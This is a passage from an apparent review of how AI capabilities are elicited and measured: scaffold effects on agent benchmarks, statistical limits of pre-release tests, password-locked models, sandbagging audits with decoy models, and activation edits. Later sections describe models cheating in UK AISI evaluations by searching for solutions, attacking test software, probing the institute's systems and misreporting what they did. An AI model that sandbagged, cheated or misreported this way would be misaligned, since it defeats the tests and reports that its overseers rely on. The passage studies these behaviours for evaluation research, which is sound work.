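Here $C$ is the compute used to train the model, and $C'$ is the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced model's score. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test without a calculator and 55% with one. If a model of the same design needs five times the training compute to score 55% without a calculator, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

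Toolformer is a real example, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translation system and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much training compute as Toolformer. By that estimate, a model without tools would need more than $20C$ to match Toolformer on these tests, so the gain is above 20. The exact gain is unknown because nobody had trained a larger model that tied with Toolformer.

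The bound also assumes that GPT-3 was trained with as little compute as its score allows, because the definition compares models trained that way. GPT-3 came from a different company and a different family of models. If a better-planned training run could have matched its score with half the compute, the bound would fall to 10.

The review covers many techniques, and this table gives one of each kind.

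| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that also searches among possible solutions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
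| Solution choice | A verifier rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Data | A small model learns from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

The prompting and scaffolding examples show what the original weights could do, but the gains from Toolformer's fine-tuning and from teaching the small model with the larger one do not, because both methods changed the weights.

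Solution choice can also work without any fine-tuning if a person does the choosing. Suppose the refund assistant writes a convincing fake receipt in one attempt out of ten, and a customer who can recognize a good one asks 20 times. The chance of getting at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

A tester who allowed one attempt per request would report a success rate of 10%.

Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from scores in published papers and ran no experiments of their own. They say they have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates together show the typical size of a benefit. Most of the gains were above 5, which is probably higher than a developer should expect from a technique picked at random, since researchers seldom publish techniques that failed. A gain can also be limited to certain tasks. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions gave a gain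 of over 3,900 on tests of instruction following and none on many other language tests.

Many people can afford these techniques. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Fine-tuning usually costs less than 1% of the original training, and a new prompt costs almost nothing. They conclude that outsiders could extend a model's abilities in ways its developer didn't foresee. They therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which a developer adds protections while the model is still some way below the level of ability the developer considers dangerous.

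### One model under two scaffolds

Scaffolds have since become products in their own right. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, describe an AI agent as a model coupled to a harness. The harness supplies context and tools and controls when the model acts, when it stops and how the system checks the results, and each of these can change a score.

SWE-bench Pro asks agents to fix real problems in software projects. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on it under SEAL, a standardized scaffold, and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from a leaderboard published by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. Under SEAL, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Changing the scaffold raised one model's score by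 9.5 points, about twice the 4.9-point gap between the first and sixth models.

Scores also vary between runs of the same agent. Liu and Han cite an experiment on a related test in which ten runs of an unchanged agent differed by up to 6 points. The gap for Claude Opus 4.5 is larger, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but published scores like these can't show which part of the scaffold was responsible.

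xAI's Grok 4 shows a wider gap on SWE-bench Verified, a similar set of software repairs. In public reports collected by Zhang and colleagues, it scored 58.6% under SWE-Agent, a programming scaffold, and between 72% and 75% under xAI's own scaffold. The higher figure is more useful to a buyer who plans to run Grok 4 with xAI's scaffold, but the lower one is fairer for comparing it with other models under SWE-Agent.

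Some of the widest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that runs the same models under several scaffolds. On 50 programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 68% under SWE-Agent and 34% under a general-purpose scaffold. The gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points. These gaps show how much lower a model scores with a scaffold that doesn't suit the job, so they are a poor guide to what an operator would gain by switching between two good scaffolds.

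Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with three models, three scaffolds and 100 programming tasks, running every pairing of model and scaffold twice. The simplest scaffold could not retry a failed step or check the result. The fullest one compressed old text, checked each step, detected when the agent was stuck in a loop, and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the simplest to the fullest raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5%, and the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each. Swapping models under a single scaffold changed the score by only 2.5 to 5 points, and which of two models scored higher often depended on the scaffold.

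### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

On these results, a buyer should worry more about the scaffold than the model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, from a far larger experiment covering 54 sets of tests. After they allowed for the difficulty of each set, the models' estimated effects spanned 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the scaffolds' spanned 0.087. By this measure, the choice of model mattered about five times as much as the choice of scaffold.

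The two results conflict less than they seem to, because each depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers compared. Suppose five models average 30, 50, 60, 62 and 64 points, and three scaffolds add 0, 5 and 9 points to any of them. A researcher who tests only the top three models finds that models differ by up to 4 points and scaffolds by up to 9. Testing all five models raises the difference between models to 34 points and leaves the difference between scaffolds at 9.

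Zhang and colleagues picked three models with similar scores on a public ranking and scaffolds ranging from bare to elaborate. They limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable strength. Shi and colleagues ran models from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, each with only two scaffolds, a shared one called Terminus-2 and one from the model's own developer. Some of their 54 sets began as plain questions and answers, where a scaffold probably helps less.

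*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds on office work and programming, such as updating records and preparing reports. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five on medical tasks. Liu and Han compared three coding products and, unlike most earlier researchers, reran many of the pairings unchanged to see how much scores vary between identical runs.

| Experiment | Models | Scaffolds per model | Tasks | Runs of each pairing |
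|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 of similar strength | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| Shi and colleagues | 8, from small to frontier | 2 | 6,627 | 3 |
| Yao and colleagues | 10, from small to frontier | 7 | 274 | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 with public weights | 5 | 107 | 3 |
| Liu and Han | 7, from small to frontier | 3 | 45 hard tasks, plus 445 others for four models | 1 to 3 |

(The row for Yao and colleagues leaves out 26 tasks with images and other media, which they scored separately.)

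Liu and Han measured the share of tasks that switched between pass and fail from one run to another. On the 45 hard tasks, the median was 13% when they reran the same model in the same scaffold, also 13% when they swapped the scaffold, and 26% when they swapped the model. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks across the three scaffolds.

A single run can easily mislead. In the first run on the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores under the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, two scaffolds differed by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant, but no difference was significant when the two runs were combined. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. Many published gains from scaffolds are smaller than 13 points.

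They also found some differences that variation between reruns doesn't explain. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse under OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, than under the other two scaffolds. OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a response is cut off at the length limit. This happened in 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. The score rose when the limit was raised, but that could have been chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode did about 14 points better than mini-SWE-agent, the simplest of the three.

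Yao and colleagues also ran Qwen3.8-27B and found that OpenCode was the best of the seven scaffolds for it, 3.4 points ahead of Claude Code. Liu and Han had found OpenCode about 8 points behind Claude Code with the same model. The two studies used different tasks, so a scaffold's advantage with a model on one kind of work may be a poor guide to how the two perform together on other work.

Yao and colleagues found gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst scaffold for nine of their ten models. They ran each model once with each scaffold, so chance may explain some of these gaps. It can't explain the gap for the tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 with the OpenCode scaffold and 25.9 with Goose.

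In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the scaffold accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, including variation from some scaffolds suiting some models better than others. Scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent produced an answer than in how good the answers were on questions answered under every scaffold. On questions about long patient histories, the model Gemma4-26B-A4B scored 0.49 under one scaffold and 0.77 under another. On longer workflows with clinical data, it scored 0.01 under both, so switching scaffolds did not make up for an ability the model seemed to lack.

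The adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to a particular test, can matter more than the scaffold. Liu and Han point to a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Shi and colleagues found four tasks in which the adapter never triggered the events the scoring program needed, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did. Low scores on such tasks are not evidence that the model lacks the ability. The test setup can also inflate scores. When Liu and Han gave agents web access in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

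### Whether stronger models need less help

If scaffolds mainly make up for a model's weaknesses, their contribution should shrink as models improve. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found some support for this in published scores on SWE-bench Verified. The OpenHands scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The stronger model had fewer failures left to fix, but this explains only part of the drop, because OpenHands also removed a smaller share of those failures, about 16% compared with 29% for the older model.

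Hu and colleagues then ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models themselves on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With the DeepSeek models, the lead was small for the weakest, larger for those in the middle, and close to zero for the strongest.

The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. On this benchmark, only the newest models consistently gained from the fuller scaffold. Qwen3.7-Max gained almost 9 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro more than 7. Weaker models may not be able to use the extra tools and procedures, which let strong models do longer work. Hu and colleagues ran every model with its built-in reasoning switched off, so the figures may differ in normal use.

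They also tested parts of a scaffold separately. With Qwen3.7-Max, adding tools for reading and editing files raised the ProgramBench score by 4.6 points, and adding helper agents with defined jobs, such as comparing the new program's behavior with the original's, raised it by 5.9 points. Summarizing old text cut the input by more than half but lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because the summaries lost details the model still needed.

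One of the programs in the test was jq. Under mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-Max ran the original program 133 times to study its behavior, and its own version then passed 25% of the checks. With the added parts, it ran the original 43 times, and its version passed 68%. The weights were the same in both cases, and the model did better by using its limited number of steps differently.

Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds. Their strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still varied by 9 points in the share of tasks it finished completely and by less than 7 in average score, which gave credit for partial work. The share of tasks finished completely varied by 13.5 points for GLM-5.3 and its smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. Stronger models seem to need less help with short repairs, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that scaffolds matter less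 as models improve.

### What a score belongs to

A score from a scaffolded test describes a model and its scaffold together, and it can be a poor guide to either alone. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a data-collection test on which two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5, while a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold fetched the pages, retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, so it left the models almost nothing to decide. The scoring program checked the form of the submission but not whether the data were correct. When the researchers made the models do the scaffold's work and scored their answers against the correct data, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974.

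Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how reliably nine sets of tests from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard rank models and particular pairs of model and scaffold. Their reliability score runs from 0, when a ranking reflects only the accidents of the test, to 1, when it would fully hold up under new conditions of the same sort. The scores were between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of pairs, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves.

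More tasks would not help much. Even with an unlimited number of them, the reliability of a ranking of models on one set of tests is at most

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2 / n_a},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ measures how much the models differ on average across scaffolds, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ measures how much each model's standing depends on the scaffold, and $n_a$ is the number of scaffolds. If $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is twice $\sigma_M^2$, two scaffolds give a reliability of 0.5 however many tasks the testers add, while eight scaffolds give 0.8.

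The refund assistant's operator cares mainly about the combination of model and scaffold the shop uses, and tests can show fairly reliably how that combination performs. The claim that the assistant agrees with the clerk in 97 of 100 cases should name the versions of both, because strictly speaking the tests no longer support it once either changes.

Scaffolds change often, and the operator may not notice. Liu and Han cite a study that counted more than two releases a day for popular coding scaffolds. Most updates probably make little difference to accuracy. With a version of Claude Code from a year earlier, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks. But the shop's supplier might start summarizing long conversations to save money, and a summary could drop the sentence in which a customer admitted using the item. The assistant would then begin to approve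 refunds that the policy forbids, even though the model's developer had changed nothing.

The operator can check for this by keeping a fixed set of test messages and running them after each update. Running them twice before the update shows how much the results vary without one. If the assistant mishandled 12 of 400 messages in the first run and 15 in the second, 14 after an update is no cause for concern, but 40 would be.

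It is harder to claim that the assistant can't do something. A tester who fails to get a fake receipt may have used a poor prompt or allowed too few attempts, or the model may have held back on purpose. Customers also aren't limited to the shop's scaffold. They can write a small program that sends the same request many times, feeds the best answer back with corrections, and checks the arithmetic elsewhere. The operator can restrict the service's tools and the number of messages it accepts, but can't control the software customers run outside it. A test for an unwanted ability therefore needs to allow for the scaffolds customers could build, including ones not yet written at release.

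## How well tests before release find what a model can do

Before releasing a general model, developers usually test it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, and some governments run their own tests. If the model completes a task without cheating, the testers know that the weights and scaffold together can do it. Failures are harder to interpret, and a developer who wants to release the model hopes for them.

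### What 300 failures prove

Suppose a tester asks the refund assistant for a fake receipt 300 times, and the shop's staff spot the fake every time. If the assistant's true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

If a model fails a task in all $n$ attempts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below roughly $3/n$, for large $n$. After 300 failures the limit is about 1%, and getting a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many attempts.

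A success rate below 1% can still be a problem. If the true rate is 0.5%, a tester will see no successes in 300 attempts about 22% of the time. A customer who sends 500 requests with a script will get at least one convincing receipt about 92% of the time.

The limit also holds only for the prompt, scaffold and tasks that the tester used. Kojima and colleagues found that a GPT-3 model did better when they added one sentence to the prompt, and no number of attempts with plain questions would have revealed how much better.

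Testers need to choose tasks as carefully as prompts. For most results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran each task ten times. A model that fails a task all ten times could still have a success rate of up to 26% on it. If a tester runs 30 hacking tasks ten times each and sees 300 failures, the model's average success rate on those 30 tasks is probably below 1%, but the result is much weaker evidence about other hacking tasks. If the model could reliably do one in 20 such tasks, there would be about a 21% chance that a random sample of 30 included none of the tasks it could do.

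UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that testers need to examine models at the upper limit of their abilities. The institute says in its trends report that it may generally underestimate that limit. No formula gives the chance that a better prompt exists, but researchers can hide a known ability in a model and see whether testers find it.

### Models with a password

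In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The finished model does well with the password in the prompt and otherwise performs about as badly as the weak model. Anyone who knows the password can measure the hidden ability, then check how much of it a tester recovers without the password.

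Fine-tuning on good demonstrations recovered most of the performance that the password unlocked. For programming and mathematics, where answers are long, a single demonstration was often enough if the researchers trained on it many times. The multiple-choice questions of MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. On a task that involved explaining the mistake in a piece of code, the model never did as well after fine-tuning as it did with the password.

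The quality of the demonstrations mattered a great deal. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their hidden level of ability. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens a conclusion Anthropic drew in 2024, when it fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to test for dangerous abilities. Fine-tuning on demonstrations may work worst when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who could demonstrate it.

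Testers who have no demonstrations to train a model on can sometimes still recognize a good answer. The researchers used such judgments to score 640 of the model's attempts, trained it on the best 64, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the programming ability. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating answers so poor that it rarely produced a good one to learn from. It failed completely on a model locked to write random text. A tester who has seen 300 failures and no successes is in a similar position, because the model has not yet produced a good answer to train on.

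Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), they found that prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Steering, which adds a fixed quantity to a model's internal activations, failed.

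### An audit with decoys

In these experiments the researchers knew there was something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by including models that were not sandbagging. A model sandbags when it conceals its true abilities during a test. Some of the researchers built five models, two with a password lock and three with no hidden ability. Another group, the auditors, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tasks, without knowing how the models were made.

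The auditors first had 160 hours in which they could read the models' answers, try prompts and inspect internal activity, then 80 hours in which they could also train the models. The percentages below are the auditors' estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Before training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many kinds of task | 25% (missed) | 96% (caught) |
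| Oak | Hid its ability on hacking tasks only | 93% (caught) | 49% (missed) |
| Baobab | Innocent, with a habit of double negatives | 92% (wrongly accused) | 92% (wrongly accused) |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes changed language | 91% (wrongly accused) | 49% (cleared) |
| Yew | Innocent copy of a small model | 95% (wrongly accused) | 95% (wrongly accused) |

The auditors were right about one model in five at first, and later about two in five. The game's rules rewarded stating high confidence, so the auditors were probably less certain than the table suggests. After the first stage, they reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

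Cedar was difficult to catch because its builders had trained it to match the weak model's probabilities for each token. Asked how many musical instruments were in a list, it correctly answered 11 with the password and answered 8 without it, which looked like an ordinary small-model mistake. The auditors also tried prompts that should not have helped an honest model, including Bible verses, but these changed the scores of innocent models about as much as Cedar's. A detector trained to recognize deception in a model's internal activity responded to Cedar across many tests, but the double negatives in Baobab also set it off, and the auditors did not trust it enough to rely on it. Their worst mistake was probably Yew, which was the same small model they had been given as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. They expected a larger model to do better, so they read Yew's ordinary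 failures as deliberate.

Training on one correct demonstration of a task worked far better. It raised Cedar's performance above the level that its password unlocked, which is how the auditors caught it. They missed Oak because they ran out of time to train it on a task that used tools. They trained it on reasoning and programming instead, saw no change in its hacking score, and became less suspicious. A later analysis showed that one demonstration of a hacking task would have raised that score by about 35 points. Training on science questions had raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points because Cedar's lock covered many tasks. Training on a related task may therefore miss a lock that covers only a few tasks.

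The same demonstrations also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on a test of graduate-level science, and the auditors kept accusing it of sandbagging. That error matters less to a developer deciding on a release than it did to the auditors, because the developer needs to know what the model can do, and the higher score is informative whether or not the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the test task to remove any sandbagging, without first proving that it exists. They also warn that ten models and one team of auditors are too few for reliable error rates, and that both locked models in the final game came from the same original model, Llama-3.3-70B.

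### Changing the model from inside

Two studies from 2026 recovered hidden abilities without retraining the model. In one, Le and colleagues recorded a model's internal activations while it answered well and while it underperformed, and found the direction in which the two sets differed. They then set the activations along that direction to their value in the good runs. In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions.

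Steering had probably failed because it did not move the activations far enough. Accuracy stayed low as the activations moved from the locked value toward the unlocked one, then jumped partway along. An edit that stops short of that point recovers almost nothing, so a tester would reasonably conclude that there was nothing to recover. A direction found with school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge of hazardous biology and hacking, but a direction found in one kind of lock did not work on another.

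To find the direction, the researchers needed examples of the model performing well, and for password-locked models they got these by using the password. Two to five pairs of examples were enough, but a tester who has never seen the ability would have to get them some other way. The method failed on models that had undergone circuit-breaking, a form of safety training that scrambles a model's processing of particular content.

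Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, switched off a few attention heads in four models that they had told to answer wrongly. They chose the heads whose activity had become least connected to that of related heads. This recovered more of the lost score than switching off random heads, and it lowered the models' scores by at most 1.25 points when they were answering honestly. Here too, the researchers could compare good and bad performance from the start.

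### Hidden on purpose or just unfound

Almost all of this evidence concerns abilities that somebody hid deliberately. Models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to, but UK AISI found no sign that they had done so unprompted in over 2,700 transcripts of past tests. An automated monitor looked for models stating an intention to underperform, so it could have missed any that underperformed without stating it. The report covers models released up to October 2025. If sandbagging is rare, most abilities that tests miss are probably ones that no tester brought out, such as making fake receipts when nobody has requested one.

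A password lock may be easier to undo with fine-tuning than a natural gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they trained their models to be good at the hidden task shortly before locking them, so the skill may have been unusually easy to recover. A lock may also depend on one simple condition, while an ordinary model's performance can depend on its prompt in much more complicated ways. In a small experiment, models they trained from scratch with the lock in place took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the number was still small.

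Prompting probably works better on ordinary models than on password-locked ones. Locked models have learned to perform badly on every prompt without the password, but ordinary models have not learned to hide the abilities that testers miss. Chain-of-thought prompting worked on ordinary models because they would write out their steps if asked. The auditors' poor results with prompts may therefore underestimate how well prompting works on ordinary models, and their good results with one demonstration may overestimate how well that method works on them.

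*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the natural case. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run, and only a large automated search had found prompts that make it do so. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of such claims while updating only 5% of the parameters they would normally adjust. The model then made such claims at 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced. For two behaviors that the search had not found, raging at the user and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. Any language model can write a false claim about running code, so the result shows how readily the model makes such claims, not whether it has a skill. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

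In all these experiments, somebody told the testers which tasks to examine, or chose the behavior in advance. The auditors missed Oak even though hacking was on their list. No one has measured how often testers think of the right task when they start without a list, as operators worried about unknown abilities usually do.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning is the most reliable way to bring out a hidden ability, but it can also create one. The audit included games of tic-tac-toe against a program that always responded to the same moves in the same way. After training on one winning game, most models could win nearly every time by repeating the moves they had seen, so their higher scores were not evidence of earlier skill. The cause of the gain is less clear for Oak. One demonstration raised its hacking score by about 35 points, while its password raised the score by only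 13. The rest of the gain may have come from what the demonstration taught it, or from an ability that the password did not unlock.

Prompts raise the same problem. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt does not supply the ability itself. Telling a model to act as a professional translator would be reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary would not. Many cases are less clear, such as a prompt that contains ten worked examples.

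Whether fine-tuning reveals a skill the model already has or teaches it a new one matters for safety, because revealing a skill usually takes less data and computing power. An outsider might do it with a few examples and little computation, while teaching a new skill takes more information. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure, in bits, how much a model absorbs from fine-tuning.

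The measure treats learning as sending a message. Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, so an answer that the model expects takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. Both then train their copies on that answer in the same way, and Alice sends the next. By the end, Bob has the trained model as well as the answers. Some of what Alice sent was still unpredictable to the finished model. The rest went into making the model better, and the excess description length (EDL) is that remainder:

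$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the number of bits that a model trained on the earlier answers needs for answer $i$, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits that the finished model needs for a new answer.

Suppose two models must tell genuine receipts from fakes. Both start by guessing, so Alice needs 1 bit to send each answer. After fine-tuning on 100 labeled receipts, both give the right answer a probability of about 93%, and she needs only 0.1 bit. If the first model guesses for four receipts and then reaches its final level at once, Alice sends $4 \times 1 + 96 \times 0.1 = 13.6$ bits. With the finished model, she would need $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ bits for 100 new receipts, so the EDL is $13.6 - 10 = 3.6$ bits. If the second model improves steadily over all 100 receipts, Alice sends an average of 0.55 bits per answer, or 55 bits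 in total, and the EDL is 45 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably already had most of the skill and needed only a hint about the task, while the second had to learn it.

A low EDL does not prove that training only elicited a skill the model already had. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can settle much of the uncertainty about the rule behind the data, and that a model's early gains may come from learning the format of the answers. Skills that matter only for rare inputs add little to the total, so an operator who measured EDL on ordinary customer messages could miss a newly taught skill at forging receipts. The result also depends on the training method. The paper works through simple artificial cases as a foundation for experiments on real models, which Donoway and colleagues say show distinct patterns for elicitation and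 teaching. No agreed number of bits separates the two, and an audit that trains on one demonstration has too little data for a useful estimate.

### When a success is not honest

Tests can also overstate what a model can do if the model cheats. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. In the institute's hacking tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the software running the test. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least sometimes, without being prompted to. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that the details of training affect cheating more than general ability does.

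When asked, the models did not reliably report what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing scores and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them. It also used a second language model to look for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as minimums because that model can miss cases.

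In one test, a setup error made the task impossible. The model wrote code, ran it on an outside internet service and tried to get into the institute's test systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The attempt was useless as a measure of the intended skill, but the testers learned something about the model that they had not set out to test.

UK AISI says cheating also seriously affected an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the nonprofit METR, which estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In its June 2026 post on the model, METR gave horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. It did not consider the figures robust.

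How testers score cheating can change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a group of long tasks, succeeds honestly in 6, fails honestly in 8 and cheats in 6. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the testers discard those attempts and 60% if they accept them. The scoring rule therefore determines whether the group falls above or below the 50% line that defines the horizon. For a safety decision, the lowest figure may not be the most cautious, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly.

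### Thresholds and "cannot rule out"

Several developers set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability that require stronger protections before further use or release. Such a rule is simple to apply when tests show that a model has reached a threshold, but it must also cover cases where testers can't tell whether it has.

According to Reuters (August 2026), in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level for hacking ability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. Applying the stricter controls before reaching a firm conclusion was a sensible way to act on inconclusive tests, and it follows the same logic as the safety buffer that Davidson and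 colleagues suggested.

The phrase "cannot rule out" gives outsiders little to check. It could describe a model that completed most of the dangerous tasks or one that failed all of them in a short test. A reader could judge the risk better from the number of attempts and tasks, the best scaffold, and the amount of fine-tuning. As it becomes harder to keep tests ahead of the models, the phrase may also apply to every new model, and it would then no longer help anyone compare them.

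### What the EU code requires

The European Union has put some of these ideas into a code for developers. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the elicitation requirements in the code's third appendix. Companies that sign must use at least state-of-the-art methods, which should minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests. Methods can include changing the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing time, and fine-tuning the model. The effort must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way others are expected to use it.

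By that standard, testing a model with one plain prompt would be inadequate if likely misusers could build a better scaffold. But the standard depends on the state of the art, and the experiments with locked models show that even good methods miss capabilities when testers lack a demonstration or pick the wrong task.

Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must also keep testing models after release. They must carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and again if certain conditions arise. Throughout the model's life, they must monitor its use, take account of serious incidents, and run lighter tests at trigger points, which they choose and explain in their safety frameworks. A trigger could be a date, a rise in the computing power available to users, or a new tool.

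The code's lighter tests, such as automated ones, do not have to meet the standards in the third appendix. A company could therefore run a routine check a year after release without fine-tuning the model or building the best current scaffold, unless the check, an incident or its monitoring gave it reason to test more thoroughly. A new scaffold can let the same model do more, so a routine check that uses the old one may miss the change.

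The safety chapter covers only models, not the systems built on them. Signatories should still consider the software they can reasonably foresee others integrating their model into, so a developer might test its model with a payment tool attached. The chapter does not require a shop that builds a refund assistant on the model to test that assistant.

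## Abilities of general language models that nobody set out to train

Tests before release cover the tasks somebody thought of. Most of what people know about other abilities comes from case reports, in which a user or tester publicly describes getting a model to do something unexpected. The refund assistant's operator will come across such reports about the model behind the service, often with the claim that nobody trained the ability. That claim can mean several things, and outsiders can seldom check it.

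### Four questions to put to a report

Before relying on a report of an untrained ability, a reader can ask four questions:

1. Was the material in the training data or the reinforcement-learning tasks? Picking up a skill from text that nobody selected for the purpose is different from learning it through exercises that somebody wrote.
2. Did earlier models lack the ability? The comparison is fair only if the earlier models had the same tools and as many attempts.
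3. Who found it, and how long after training? If customers found it after release, the developer's tests missed it, or the developer knew and said nothing.
4. Has anyone else reproduced it? A screenshot shows that a model succeeded once, and whoever posted it may have discarded fifty failures.

Outsiders can answer most of this with some work, but only the developer can say for certain what went into training, and developers rarely publish their data or reinforcement-learning tasks.

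### Code, chess and photographs

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and began giving outsiders access in June. By July, users were posting demonstrations in which they described part of a web page in English and GPT-3 wrote the code for it. OpenAI had not set out to make a programming tool, but most of the training text came from web pages, many of which contain code next to an explanation of what it does.

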